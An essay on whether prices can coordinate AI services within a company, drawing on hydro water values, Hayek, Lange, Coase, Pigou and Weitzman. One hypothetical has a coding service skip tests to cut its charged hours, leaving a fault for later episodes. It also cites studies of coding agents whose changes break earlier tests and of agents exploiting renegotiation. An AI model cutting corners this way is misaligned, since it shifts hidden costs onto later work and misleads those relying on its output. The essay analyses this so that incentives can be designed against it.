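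The theory of water values doesn't depend on who owns the plants. Read's *Water Values under 100% Renewable Electricity*, a paper on the site of New Zealand's Electricity Authority, notes that planners developed the theory mainly in public-sector systems and that it applies equally to central planning and to a perfectly competitive market. Water values are therefore good evidence that prices can carry a tradeoff through time, but not that independent owners do better than a central planner.

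### What a stored price leaves out

A price doesn't include the reasons behind it. Suppose the company stores 2.50 because it expects the job worth 12 in episode 3, but the client cancels and a 4-hour job worth 8 arrives instead. A service that knows only the stored price refuses this job, and the hours go unused. The update rule would help, since it lowers the price when services spend less than the target. But the rule responds only to requests for hours, while a service that knew why the hours were being saved could respond to the cancellation at once.

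Commitments also get lost between episodes. Suppose the service in episode 1 promises a client 2 hours in episode 3 for a job worth 4 in total. At a price of 2.50 per hour, the service in episode 3 would refuse that job and break the promise. Lowering the price to 2 would make it accept the job, but also every other job worth 2 per hour. The company should instead set the promised hours aside and apply the price only to the rest.

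New Zealand does something similar with water. Some lakes hold contingent storage, which the rules let generators use only to avoid a power shortage, however high the price of power rises. The restriction exists because of environmental and community requirements. The NZ Herald reported that the grid operator, Transpower, had decided not to ease access to this water for the winter of 2025.

### Costs that arrive in a later episode

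A service can also save hours now in a way that uses more hours later. Suppose the company has 10 hours, enough to finish all three jobs and earn 27, and the stored price is 1.50 an hour. The service in episode 1 skips some tests and finishes in 3 hours instead of 4, which raises its value minus its charge from 2 to 3.50. But the untested code has a fault that adds 2 hours to the job in episode 3. That job now needs 6 hours and only 5 are left, so the company can't finish it and earns 15 instead of 27.

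The price update makes this worse. The target is now 3⅓ hours per episode. With a step of 0.6, an honest 4-hour job raises the stored price from 1.50 to 1.90, while the shortcut lowers it to 1.30 even though hours have become scarcer.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, measured this kind of effect. They took 100 sequences of three successive changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. Coding agents made each later change twice, starting once from the human developers' earlier work and once from their own. Across 1,996 pairs, the agents' completion rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own work. When all earlier tests also had to pass, the gap was 14.0 points.

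Most of this came from faults that existing tests could detect. Two thirds of the agents' starting versions failed tests from earlier changes. When the inherited code passed those tests and the next task was still unsolved, the agents did about as well as when they started from the developers' code. A company could therefore prevent much of the later harm by running all earlier tests before it accepts an episode's work. The projects were mostly small, though, and the sequences had only three steps. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) also cites research in which repeated refinement introduced defects that correctness tests missed.

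### Making the first episode pay

In episode 1, the company could charge the service for the shortcut by recording a liability in its accounts for the 2 hours due in episode 3. The shortcut would then cost the service 7.50 for 5 hours, more than the 6 it would cost to do the job properly, and the price would rise after episode 1 instead of falling. But someone would have to know in episode 1 that the 2 hours will be due. Models forecast even their own token use poorly, and the agents in Pan and colleagues' experiment never saw the tests they failed.

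A deposit postpones the estimate. The service's owner could leave 4.50 with the company and get it back after episode 3, minus 1.50 for every hour of repairs. The shortcut would then gain the owner 1.50 but lose them 3 of the deposit. The company has to collect the money in advance because a service that has stopped can't pay a later bill. It must also show that the extra hours came from the shortcut and not from a difficult job. Pan and colleagues could tell the two apart because they ran every later task from two starting points, but doing the same here would double the cost of the work and require a sound version for comparison. The 3 is also less than the company's loss of 12, because the price of an hour understates the damage when a missing hour stops a whole job.

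Under a contract for later delivery, one provider could agree in episode 1 to do the jobs in episodes 1 and 3 for a fixed charge of 8 hours. It would then have to do any extra work its own shortcut caused, and nobody would have to trace the fault. However, the company must be able to describe the later job when it signs, and it can't give that job to a better provider that appears in the meantime.

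Where many traders buy and sell such contracts, the contract prices can also improve the stored price. Penn State describes research by Kelly Neill, who used market bids to estimate how the operator of a major hydroelectric scheme values its water. The estimated value moved almost one for one with the price of electricity futures, which are contracts for later delivery. It did not change when a connected river stopped flowing, although water was then worth more for other uses.

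Contracts can cover only contingencies that someone has thought to trade. Economists call markets incomplete when people can't buy and sell delivery at every future date under every possible circumstance. If each episode can turn out in three ways, ten episodes have 59,049 possible histories, and a complete set of markets would need a price for an hour of work in each. Even electricity markets, which have active futures trading, are incomplete. Tarufelli, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Hydropower as a Grid-Scale Storage Resource*, estimate that 10 percent more water in storage lowers the risk premium in power prices by 5 percent, but most electricity markets do not pay for stored energy.

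A fault from episode 1 might not appear until episode 9, after the company has returned the deposit, and in circumstances that no contract mentions. The service that repairs it then needs a record of which tests the earlier service skipped.

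## Does the knowledge problem still hold when AI services can pool what they know?

A stored price leaves out the reasons behind it, which is a drawback for a service that has to repair an old fault. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, considered this omission a great advantage. He argued that the facts needed to allocate resources well are too scattered, and change too fast, for anyone to collect them all, so people need a signal that lets them act sensibly without those facts. AI services can copy and exchange records far more easily than people can, which may weaken his argument.

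### Knowledge of time and place

Hayek begins with a planner who knows everyone's preferences and all the available resources. The planner's problem is then purely one of logic, like that of the payroll manager who has the whole table of values. Hayek objects that nobody in a real economy has all this information.

Hayek grants that a panel of well-chosen experts might hold the best scientific knowledge. His concern is "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as the fact that a machine stands idle half the day, that a worker has an unused skill, or that surplus stock could cover an interruption in supplies. A shipper who fills tramp steamers that would otherwise sail half empty earns a living from facts that few other people know and that are useless once the ship has left.

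A central board that had to gather such facts before issuing orders would act too late. Hayek holds that economic problems arise only from change, and that production continues because people make new arrangements every day, as when one supplier steps in for another that fails to deliver. Reports to the board would also lose detail, because compiling statistics means lumping together items that differ in place and quality, and the right decision may depend on those differences.

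The person on the spot still has to fit each decision to the rest of the economy, and prices help with that. In Hayek's example, either a new use for tin has appeared or a source of tin has disappeared. The price rises, and users of tin don't need to know which happened. Suppose replacing tin with another metal would cost a can maker $33 for each kilogram of tin replaced. It keeps buying tin at $30 a kilogram and switches at $36. Its switch makes the other metal scarcer, so users of that metal adjust too. Tens of thousands of people use less tin, though perhaps only a handful know why.

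Hayek adds that even a single mind with all the data would attach a number to each scarce resource and consult those numbers when something changed, rather than work through every relationship again. These numbers are in effect shadow prices. He doesn't claim that price adjustments are perfect, and he says that prices work less well as they become more rigid.

### A planning board that adjusts prices

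Part of the essay addresses economists who accepted that allocation needs prices but thought a government could set them. Vilfredo Pareto and Enrico Barone had described a socialist economy in balance as a set of simultaneous equations, whose solution would give the right prices. Hayek and Lionel Robbins replied that nobody could solve thousands of such equations in practice. Lange (1936), in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism*, answered that a central planning board could find the right prices by trial and error, without solving the equations. In his plan, which Econlib's *Oskar Ryszard Lange* summarises, the government owns the major industries and the board sets prices.

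In *A Note on Socialist Economics*, Lerner (1936) corrected Lange's instructions for factory managers. Lange wanted each plant to produce at its lowest average cost, and each industry to adjust its output until the price equalled that cost. Lerner objected that this copied a side effect of competition instead of what makes competition useful. His managers would take prices as given and expand output as long as the price covered the cost of one more unit, even if the plant ran at a loss.

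For example, suppose a plant's machinery costs 1,000 a day whether or not it runs, and the plant can make 100 units a day, each using materials worth 5. The lowest average cost is 15 per unit. If customers will pay only 8, a plant that must cover its average cost closes. Under Lerner's rule, it makes all 100 units, because each is worth 3 more than its materials and the machinery has no other use.

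Lerner's managers behave like the services in dual decomposition, and Lange's board acts as the price-setter. But a price-setter in a computer can finish searching for the right prices before work starts, whereas people in Lange's economy would trade at the wrong prices while the board searched. In a later essay, Lange admits that his plan assumed prices would settle. He accepts that real markets adjust slowly, overshoot and may never reach balance, a possibility Scarf demonstrated with his three-trader economy.

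Almost thirty years after the original article, Lange's new answer to Hayek and Robbins was "so what's the trouble?" He thought a computer could solve the equations in less than a second, and he now saw the market as a computing device from before the electronic age. He would still use the market for problems too large for any computer and for the consumer goods that people already bought in shops.

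A fast computer could overcome the objection that planners can't solve the equations, but in 1945 Hayek raised a different one. He wrote that anyone who assumes that one mind has all the data has assumed the problem away. The computer needs data on what each factory can do, and the people who know this would have to supply it.

Lange's original plan is harder to dismiss, because managers keep their knowledge and report only quantities. But the planning board still has to decide which items share a price and how often to change it. Suppose a company charges $60 for an hour on any processor, but one machine has already loaded the payroll data and another would need half an hour to load it. A single price doesn't reflect that difference. A board in 1936 could hardly have set a price for each machine every afternoon, but a program can do it every second, so this part of the objection is much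 weaker for a company's own computers than it was for a national economy.

### How little the participants have to say

Hayek claimed that prices economise on knowledge, but he didn't compare them with other methods. The economist Leonid Hurwicz began a research programme to find out how little information a method needs to reach an efficient plan. Segal's *Communication in Economic Mechanisms* (2006) explains why the standard theorems about markets had not answered this question. One theorem shows that announcing the right prices is enough to prove a plan efficient, but not that prices are necessary. Another shows that every efficient plan in a convex economy has such prices, but anyone with the information to calculate them could simply impose the plan.

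Researchers in this programme imagined that someone who already knows an efficient plan announces it along with some numbers. Each participant checks the announcement against private information and accepts or rejects it, and the plan passes if everyone accepts. In the example with 6 units of compute, the announcement would be a price of 4 and amounts of 4 and 2 units. Each service can use its own value formula to check that it would buy its assigned amount at that price.

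Hurwicz, and separately Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter, found that in convex economies no method can reach an efficient allocation by communicating fewer numbers than prices and quantities, provided that small changes in the economy cause only small changes in the numbers communicated. James Jordan later proved that the price method is the only one that does this with so few numbers and also leaves nobody worse off than if they had stayed out.

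These proofs don't cover indivisible work. For that case, *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* (Nisan and Segal, 2006) proves that any exchange of messages that always finds the best plan must also reveal prices that support it, even if no message mentions a price.

An example from Segal illustrates the theorem. Two services want one machine, and each values it at 0, 1, 2 or 3. Reporting both values takes four bits, but two are enough. The first service reports only whether its value is low (0 or 1) or high (2 or 3), and the second then decides who gets the machine. If the first reports "low", the second takes the machine unless its own value is 0. If the first reports "high", the second takes it only if its own value is 3. The machine always goes to a service that values it most, and each possible exchange also implies a price.

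| First service reports | Machine goes to | Price that supports this |
|---|---|---|
| Low | First service | 0 |
| Low | Second service | 1 |
| High | First service | 2 |
| High | Second service | 3 |

In the third row, the first service's value must be 2 or 3 and the second's must be 2 or less. At a price of 2, the first is willing to buy and the second has nothing to gain by buying.

The general proof uses the same idea. Suppose some messages have established that a plan is the best. Each service's messages limit how much it could gain by switching to any alternative plan. The plan has to be the best for every combination of values still possible, so for any alternative, the services' largest possible gains can't add up to more than zero. If each service has to pay its largest possible gain to switch, it has no reason to switch, and these payments are the supporting prices. The proof assumes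 that everyone is honest, so it applies to services within one company as well as to rivals.

### A price for every bundle

The supporting prices may have to differ between services and apply to whole bundles. Nisan and Segal show that when two services divide L indivisible items, every method may have to reveal a price for each of the 2ᴸ − 1 possible bundles.

Suppose two services are dividing two time slots. One values the morning slot at 3, the afternoon slot at 4 and both together at 10. The other values them at 6, 7 and 10. All four ways of dividing the slots are worth 10 in total, so a tiny change in any value would make some division better or worse than the others. To confirm that a division is among the best, the services' messages must determine every one of these values, and the prices must match them exactly. For any list of values one service has, another could have values that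 make every division worth the same total, so in the worst case the services need a price for every combination of items.

Nisan and Segal wrote that the billion or so numbers needed for 30 items were beyond any human or machine. A computer can now send that many within minutes, but each extra item doubles the number required, and 60 items would need more than a billion billion. The services also have to work out each of these values.

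Settling for a good plan instead of the best one doesn't always make the amount of communication manageable. With two services, selling all the items as one package to the higher bidder guarantees at least half the best total value. Any guarantee above half needs a number of bits that also grows exponentially with the number of items, from at least 155 million (about 19 megabytes) for 30 items to nearly 15,000 terabytes for 60. These figures are for the worst case, but Nisan and Segal also found distributions of values for which the average case is just as bad. They don't claim that those distributions are realistic.

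The task is easier when the values services place on items are restricted. If the items are substitutes, one price per item is enough. If an item adds less value the more a service already has, a coordinator can assign items one at a time, each to the service that reports the highest extra value for it. This guarantees at least half the best total value and requires one number per service for each item. If the items are identical, as tokens are, services can get within a few percent of the best total by sending very short messages.

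A market does not always need less communication than a central integrator. Prices save communication when resources are divisible or interchangeable. When the value lies in particular combinations, describing everything to a centre can take as little communication as using prices. For example, if two services can value bundles of L items in any way, one can report all its values and the other can then choose the best plan. That takes 2ᴸ − 1 numbers, exactly as many as the prices would.

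### When local knowledge can move

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens Hayek's case by making local knowledge transferable and by increasing how much a centre can process. Their model concerns who should own the assets of a business, such as two cafes in one chain. Each cafe manager can put effort into learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat, but no contract can specify that effort in advance. The two managers and the headquarters divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, a formula that pays each party according to what it adds to the groups it could join. A manager who owns her cafe could earn something without headquarters, so she gets a larger share and has more reason to make the effort. But a headquarters that owns both cafes can coordinate them, which makes the effort more productive.

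Two numbers describe this tradeoff. Take the value of a little more effort by one manager when headquarters works with her cafe alone. The coordination multiplier λ is the factor by which this value rises when headquarters directs both cafes. The autonomy share α is the fraction of it that she could achieve without headquarters. Central ownership rewards her extra effort with λ/6 of the value, and local ownership with 1/6 + α/2, while the rest of her reward is the same in both cases. Central ownership therefore gives her the stronger incentive when

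λ > 1 + 3α.

The proportional gain from coordination must exceed three times the share that a manager could achieve alone. If she could achieve 20 percent alone, coordination must make her effort more than 60 percent more valuable. If she could achieve nothing alone, any gain from coordination is enough. Central ownership can still win below this threshold because it strengthens the headquarters' own incentives.

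The result reverses if only the manager can hold the local knowledge. The cafe is then worth nothing to headquarters without that knowledge, so owning it brings no gain from coordination and local ownership is better. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig regard this as Hayek's case and argue that AI is ending it. Software can digitise old records, learn skills from recordings of experts at work, and find patterns in sales data that no shopkeeper would notice. Knowledge in this form can move to headquarters.

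The other change is in how much headquarters can process. If a chain has N cafes and headquarters can handle only K of them, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 cafes, an autonomy share of 0.2 and a headquarters that can handle 10 cafes, central ownership is certain to be justified only if coordination makes effort 12 times as valuable. If AI lets headquarters handle all 100, the required multiple falls to 1.2.

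Their evidence comes mostly from earlier computer systems. In the 1980s, headquarters software at the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields told each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out samples. Walmart's head office used live sales data to choose each store's stock. The four largest American retailers had less than 15 percent of sales in the 1970s and have over 40 percent today. The two company cases are direct evidence that decisions moved to head office, in work that repeats daily in hundreds of similar shops. Market share is weaker evidence of this, since a chain can grow while giving its managers more freedom.

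Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list forces that favour local decisions. Models do badly on rare cases with little data, and people are still better at reading faces and handling objects. Signals take time to travel, so trading software and drones can't always wait for a distant controller. Contracts between machines will be incomplete, so an agent may need authority to act when something unforeseen happens. Privacy and competition laws can prevent one company from pooling data, and some laws require a human decision. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect these cases to cover a shrinking share of the economy, but that depends on how far AI improves.

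The model fits some AI services better than others. Owning nothing doesn't make a coding service try less hard when a company runs it on a rented AI model, so the 3α term matters little inside the company. It does matter for an independent provider, which has more reason to develop a speciality if it can sell it elsewhere. The model also describes processing in terms of how many assets headquarters can handle. It leaves out the bundle problem, in which adding one item doubles the number of values to consider.

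### Why firms give orders

Prices reduce how much each participant needs to know, yet companies make little use of them internally. The economist Ronald Coase tried to explain why in his 1937 essay *The Nature of the Firm*. He observed that a worker usually changes departments because a manager told him to, not because a price changed. His explanation was that using prices is costly, because someone has to find out what they are and negotiate a contract for each exchange. A firm replaces many of these contracts with one, in which an employee agrees to follow instructions within certain limits. It grows until organising one more exchange internally costs as much as carrying it out on the market.

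These costs are large relative to small AI tasks. Renaming a setting takes a coding service seconds, and an auction to assign the job would cost more than the work. In Gemp and colleagues' HotpotQA test, preparing the bidding cost far more than the agents' own work. AI could make bargaining cheaper, since agents can exchange offers in moments, but it also lets one manager supervise more work. Coase's argument therefore doesn't settle which way AI will move the boundary, and Krishnan's small experiment on markets and hubs can't establish where it lies.

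The statistician Cosma Shalizi suggests that the difficulties of central planning and of markets grow together. In his online note *Duality between Knowledge Centralization and Market Completeness*, first written in 2004, he observes that the usual guarantee that prices can balance a whole economy depends on complete markets, which require an enormous number of prices. Removing the planner may thus replace one agent facing an impossible problem with many agents facing unbearable trading costs.

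Shalizi wonders whether a theorem could express this as a tradeoff: the less a centre knows, the more markets are needed for the same quality of result. He calls the thought "seriously underbaked" and suspects that it restates the work of Oliver Williamson, an economist who compared the costs of markets and hierarchies. Nisan and Segal's result on bundles offers some support for the tradeoff, because the number of prices grows as fast as the description a centre would need. But their result covers only a single allocation and doesn't count the cost of trading.

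### What a service knows and a centre doesn't

When one company runs all the services, a centre can get most of what they know. The coding service's whole record of its work is a file, and another model can read an exact copy. Nobody could copy the shipper's knowledge of steamers that way. The remaining obstacle is the amount the centre has to read. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give 200,000 to a million tokens as the most that models could take in at once. If 20 services have each read 300,000 tokens of different material, the total is 6 million, and the centre has to read more whenever something changes.

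Moving context also costs money, so the IEMAS router saved money by sending each question to a model that had already processed the conversation. Summaries are cheaper, but like Hayek's statistics they leave out details that can matter. The coding service might report that two minor faults remain without mentioning that one of them is in code that the holiday-pay calculation also uses. Larger and cheaper models will reduce this problem, so it only weakly supports a lasting argument against a central integrator.

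Some knowledge doesn't exist until a service works it out. Segal points out that participants may have to spend effort to learn their own preferences. In the payroll example, a manager who wants the full table needs 18 estimates. At a price of $600 a block, each service can confirm its request by estimating only the last block it would take and the next one, for a total of six estimates. This works only because later blocks are worth less than earlier ones. When estimates take a lot of work, a price can reduce that work even if every service would report everything.

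AI models forecast their own chance of success poorly, and the companies that own them can't reliably predict it for a particular task either. This is a problem for the claim that AI makes local knowledge transferable, since nobody has this knowledge to transfer. It is equally a problem for prices, because Hayek's argument assumes that the person on the spot knows more than the central planning board. Whoever keeps records of many past attempts is better placed to estimate that chance than either the service or a centre that reads only the current job.

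The barrier to pooling knowledge is most durable between organisations. A hospital's service may know which patients can wait for a scan, and a supplier's service may know that a machine is about to fail. Both could share these facts instantly, but the hospital may be legally bound to keep them private, and the supplier would weaken its bargaining position. Better models wouldn't remove either obstacle. A bid for scanner time still reveals something about how urgent the need is, but much less than the patients' files would. The knowledge problem therefore persists here much as Hayek described it, although he attributed it to the difficulty of conveying knowledge, and here it arises because owners have reasons to withhold what they know.

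## What happens to costs that no price records?

A bid for scanner time reflects what the scan is worth to the bidder but leaves out any cost to people who don't bid. Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside the trade an externality.

AI services can easily impose costs that no price records. Suppose a coding service runs the full set of tests after every small edit because it isn't charged for testing. Each run makes five other teams wait two minutes for the shared test system, so one edit wastes ten minutes of other people's time. Another service might collect prices from the web by fetching a small shop's pages thousands of times an hour, leaving the owner to pay for extra server capacity. A shortcut that leaves more work for a later episode also imposes such a cost, but on a service that hasn't started yet.

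The company owns the test system, so it can treat test time as another shared limit and give it a price. But the shop's server isn't in the company's accounts, and nobody at the company sees the shop's bills.

### A charge equal to the harm

In the example with 6 units of compute, the price settled at 4, service 1 got 4 units, service 2 got 2, and their work was worth 42. Now suppose that each unit service 1 uses causes a harm of 3 to an outsider, such as the shop. The total harm is 12, so the plan is worth 30 after subtracting it.

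The economist Arthur Pigou argued in 1920 for taxes that reflect the size of such a harm. These became known as Pigouvian taxes, according to *Prices versus quantities*, a chapter on environmental policy. Under such a tax, service 1 pays the price of compute plus the charge, and the price adjusts until requests again add up to 6.

| Charge per unit on service 1 | Service 1 gets | Service 2 gets | Value of the work | Harm | Total after harm |
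|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 42 | 12 | 30 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 2.67 | 41.33 | 10 | 31.33 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 40.5 | 9 | 31.5 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 36 | 6 | 30 |

A charge of 3 gives the best total. A charge of 6 gives the same total as no charge, and a charge of 9 lowers the total to 25.5. The loss grows with the square of the error, so small errors reduce the total only slightly. A charge of 2 still achieves eight ninths of the possible gain.

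The price-setter can't find the right charge by trial and error, as it does for compute, because total requests are 6 in every row and the outsider sends none. Someone has to measure the harm. If the outsider reports the harm and also receives the money, it has a reason to overstate the harm, and its most profitable claim would be 7.5 per unit. Service 1 would then use 1.5 units, the outsider would make a profit of 6.75, and the total would fall to 28.1, less than with no charge. Service 1 has a reason to understate the harm because it pays the charge.

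### Bargaining over a right

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), Coase argued that protecting a neighbour from the damage a business does harms the business, so the question is which of the two harms to allow. He objected that economists following Pigou asked instead how to restrain the business.

In Coase's example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's land. Two steers destroy 3 tons of crops a year and three destroy 6, and a ton sells for $1. If the rancher is liable for the damage, a third steer costs him $3 a year in compensation. If he isn't liable, the farmer would pay him up to $3 a year to do without it, so keeping it costs him the $3 he could have received. Either way, he keeps the third steer only if it brings in at least $3 a year more than its other costs.

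The compute example works the same way. Suppose service 1 has the right to cause the harm. Moving one unit from service 1 to service 2 would cut the value of the services' work by 1.5 and spare the outsider 3, so a payment of 2 from the outsider leaves both sides better off. Moving another unit would cut that value by 4.5, more than the outsider would pay, so they stop at 3 units each. If the outsider has the right to be free of harm, it sells permission unit by unit. The third unit is worth 4.5 to the services and the fourth only 1.5, so the outsider sells three. The plan is the same in both cases, but the right determines who pays whom. No official has to know the size of the harm.

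Bargaining can also lead to solutions that a charge does not. Suppose the shop could avoid all the harm by spending 4 on a cache, which stores copies of its pages. The best plan is then to buy the cache and let service 1 keep its 4 units, which gives a total of 38. With no charge, the shop would buy the cache even without bargaining, to avoid a harm of 12. With a charge of 3 still in force, the total is 36.5 if the shop buys the cache. If the shop receives the charge as compensation, it has no reason to buy the cache, and the total is 31.5.

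Coase didn't expect bargaining to work this smoothly in practice. The parties have to find each other, negotiate, write a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. This is often too expensive, and then the outcome depends on who holds the right at the start. Suppose a deal costs 15 to make. If service 1 holds the right, the plan stays at 4 and 2 units and is worth 30. If the outsider holds it, service 1 can't run and the total is 18. Where smoke affects a very large number of people, Coase thought government regulation might do better than either a market or a single firm, though he doubted that it usually would.

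### When a cap works better than a charge

A company could also cap service 1 at 3 units, which gives the same total of 31.5 as the right charge. Weitzman (1974) pointed out in *Prices vs. Quantities* that finding the right cap takes exactly the same information as finding the right charge. The two lead to different results only when whoever sets them lacks some of that information.

Suppose a service uses hours on the shared test system. On average, one more hour is worth 10 minus the hours it already has, but the true value is equally likely to be 1 higher or 1 lower, and only the service knows which. At 6 hours, one more hour does harm worth 4. The company can charge 4 per hour or cap the service at 6 hours. With the charge, the service uses 7 hours if its value is high and 5 if it is low, while with the cap it uses 6 in both cases.

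Which is better depends on how the harm grows. The table gives the average loss compared with the plan the company would choose if it knew everything.

| Rule | Each extra hour does the same harm | Each extra hour does 3 more harm than the last |
|---|---|---|
| Charge of 4 per hour | 0 | 1.125 |
| Cap of 6 hours | 0.5 | 0.125 |

Weitzman's formula for the advantage of the charge is

σ² × (c − h) / (2c²),

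where c is how fast the value of an extra hour falls as hours are added, h is how fast the harm of an extra hour rises, and σ² is the average squared error in the estimate of the service's value. Here σ² and c are both 1, so the advantage is 0.5 when h is 0 and −1 when h is 3. A cap is better when the harm of an extra hour rises faster than its value falls. The formula is an approximation for modest errors, and it assumes that the company's errors about value and about harm are unrelated.

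For the shop, each page fetched does about the same harm as the last, so the formula favours a charge. With security breaches, giving a service access to one more system may do almost no harm until its connections together lead from the open internet to the payroll records, and then a single connection can expose every customer. If the company charges for each connection, it can't be sure how many the service will buy. Weitzman's example is a rescue operation that needs a certain number of aircraft. Ordering them from airlines wastes money, because some airlines could supply them more cheaply than others, but offering a set price might bring too few.

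Charges compare better with caps when many services share the limit and their values vary independently. Suppose ten services replace the one in the table, each needing about a tenth of the hours. Their differences largely cancel out, and a charge moves hours to where they are worth most. Even with the steeply rising harm, the charge then beats ten separate caps by 0.35. But if all ten values rise and fall together, the caps keep their full advantage of 1. This may well happen with services built on the same AI model, since the same tasks tend to be hard for all of them.

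The company can also cap the total hours and let the services buy shares of them, an approach *Prices versus quantities* associates with a 1968 work by the economist John Dales. The cap limits the harm, and the price only determines which services get the hours. With ten independent services, this approach beats separate caps by 0.45, so it also does slightly better than the charge.

Weitzman noted that the choice between prices and caps hardly matters if planners can adjust continually and everyone responds at once. A company can change the charge for test time every minute as the queue grows, so his case for caps is weak for test time. It remains strong for breaches, because the company may discover a breach months after the access that caused it.

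### Could AI agents make the bargaining cheap?

Several writers have argued that AI agents will revive Coase's remedy, which often fails because deals cost too much to make. Seb Krier, who leads frontier policy development at Google DeepMind, makes the most detailed case in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, which he wrote in a personal capacity. He imagines that everyone has a personal agent that knows their preferences. A family with an asthmatic child sets a high price for diesel trucks entering its street. A delivery truck's agent compares this price with the cost of another route, then pays or goes round. If a neighbour is in labour, every agent drops its price to clear the road. An automated escrow would hold the payments, and courts would settle disputes.

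Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, also holds that AI is collapsing these costs. He commented on a draft of Krier's essay, so the two aren't independent sources. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, economists at MIT, Harvard and Boston University, are more cautious. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, they agree that agents could learn prices, negotiate, and write and monitor contracts at very low cost, but warn that the overall result may still be poor if agents harm one another or know different things. They also expect congestion. An agent can send a thousand offers for almost nothing, but a thousand recipients then have to deal with them, which is a new cost that no price records.

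Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between language models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, in which the buyer knew the level of demand and the seller didn't. The models agreed in 98.9 percent of cases and achieved 95.4 percent of the possible gain before counting delay. They took about three rounds on average, where theory predicts 1.25, and Liang and Xu calculate that this delay would reduce the gain by 21 to 34 percent of what was possible. That figure depends on the loss they assumed for each round, and three rounds between machines may take only seconds. The prompts also gave the models the payoff formulas, so they didn't have to work out what a deal was worth, as the shop and the scraping service would.

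Faster bargaining doesn't give anyone a reason to be honest. In the compute example, the outsider could claim that a unit does harm worth 1.6 instead of 3 in order to pay less, and the services could claim that giving it up costs them 2.9 instead of 1.5. If both do so, there is no deal. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no trading scheme can fully remove this problem, and *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) reports that even the strongest agents left some gains unrealised. Krier suggests using cryptographic proofs to protect people's data during bargaining. These could hide an asthmatic child's medical record, but they wouldn't stop the family's agent from overstating its price.

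Easy bargaining can even weaken a deal, because it also makes the deal easy to reopen. Suppose the shop spends money adapting its site for the scraping service in return for a promised fee. The service can then insist on paying less, a tactic called hold-up. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that option contracts, which give one side the right to trade on agreed terms, did not prevent hold-up between two frontier models when the models could renegotiate the contracts.

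### Holdouts and free riders

When a deal needs everyone's consent, one person can hold out for more. To address this, Krier proposes a bargaining club in which each homeowner privately enters the least they would accept from a developer, and software combines the figures into one offer that pays everyone the same. He argues that overstating one's minimum only risks losing the deal.

People can gain by overstating the compensation they need if their own figures affect the payment. Suppose three neighbours would accept 2, 3 and 5, and a developer would pay up to 24 in total. If all must agree and all receive the same amount, the highest figure sets the payment at 5 each. By claiming 7, the third neighbour raises everyone's payment to 7, and the developer still accepts the total of 21. A claim of 9 would bring the total to 27, and the deal would fail. An offer fixed in advance would remove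 the temptation to overclaim, but a developer who doesn't know the figures might offer 4 and lose a deal worth making.

Krier adds two safeguards that would discourage bluffing. Owners who name high prices would pay a regular tax on the price they claim, and a group that vetoes a project would compensate those who lose by the veto. But a holdout wouldn't volunteer for either, so some authority has to impose them and calculate the losses, which brings back part of the regulation that bargaining was supposed to replace.

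If the party causing the harm has the right to cause it, the difficulty is free riding. Suppose a factory's smoke does harm worth 3 to each of 10,000 residents, and the factory would stop for 20,000. The residents' agents could form a coalition at once, as Krier envisages, and ask each resident for 2. But a resident who refuses saves 2 and still gets clean air if the others pay enough.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) develops this objection for companies that replace workers with AI. Laid-off workers spend less, which reduces sales for every firm in the industry, so a firm that automates gets the full saving but bears only part of the lost demand. Suppose there are ten firms, and automating a task saves 70 in wages but destroys 35 in demand, of which each firm bears 3.5. Suppose also that automation gets harder as it spreads, so that a firm that ignored demand would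 automate 70 percent of its tasks. The table applies the paper's formulas to these figures.

| Agreement | Tasks automated | Profit per task, compared with no automation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | 1.2 |
| All ten firms | 35% | 6.1 |
| Nine firms: members | 38.5% | 5.1 |
| Nine firms: the one outside | 66.5% | 10.0 |

All ten firms gain from a joint agreement, but each would gain more by staying out while the others keep it. Faster negotiation doesn't change these gains, so Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that the obstacle is incentives, not the cost of bargaining. They also argue that rivals couldn't check one another's automation, while a tax authority could demand records. A tax of 31.5 per automated task would bring every firm to 35 percent. As in the compute example, an imprecise tax would achieve much of the gain. Their model is theoretical, and its result depends on laid-off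 workers not regaining their full income, so it doesn't establish how large the problem is. Its point about agreements applies to any harm spread thinly over many parties.

Many simultaneous deals can also interfere with one another. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a dozen agents request a licence for the same content at once. The owner's agent takes this as a sign of high demand and raises its price, and all twelve refuse. In another case, one agent offers a discount only after three refusals, but the other stops negotiating after two, so they never agree.

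In *Will money still exist in the agentic economy?*, Rohit Krishnan and Imas tested trading among agents that each owned one good and wanted another. Barter worked with a few agents, but with 8 to 12, fewer than half the trades succeeded. A central planner helped only slightly. When they added money and an exchange that took bids and offers, every trade succeeded. The experiment was small and none of its goods harmed anyone, but it suggests that agents need a common market built by someone else.

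### People without an agent

Krier's scheme counts only harms to people whose agents take part. The owner of a small website may have no agent, and a person who doesn't know that a service is using their data can't name a price for it. Krier proposes vouchers that would give everyone a basic agent. But in Liang and Xu's experiment, the weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 percent for mid-range models and none for the strongest. A basic agent might therefore do its user more harm than good unless a separate program checks each deal for losses.

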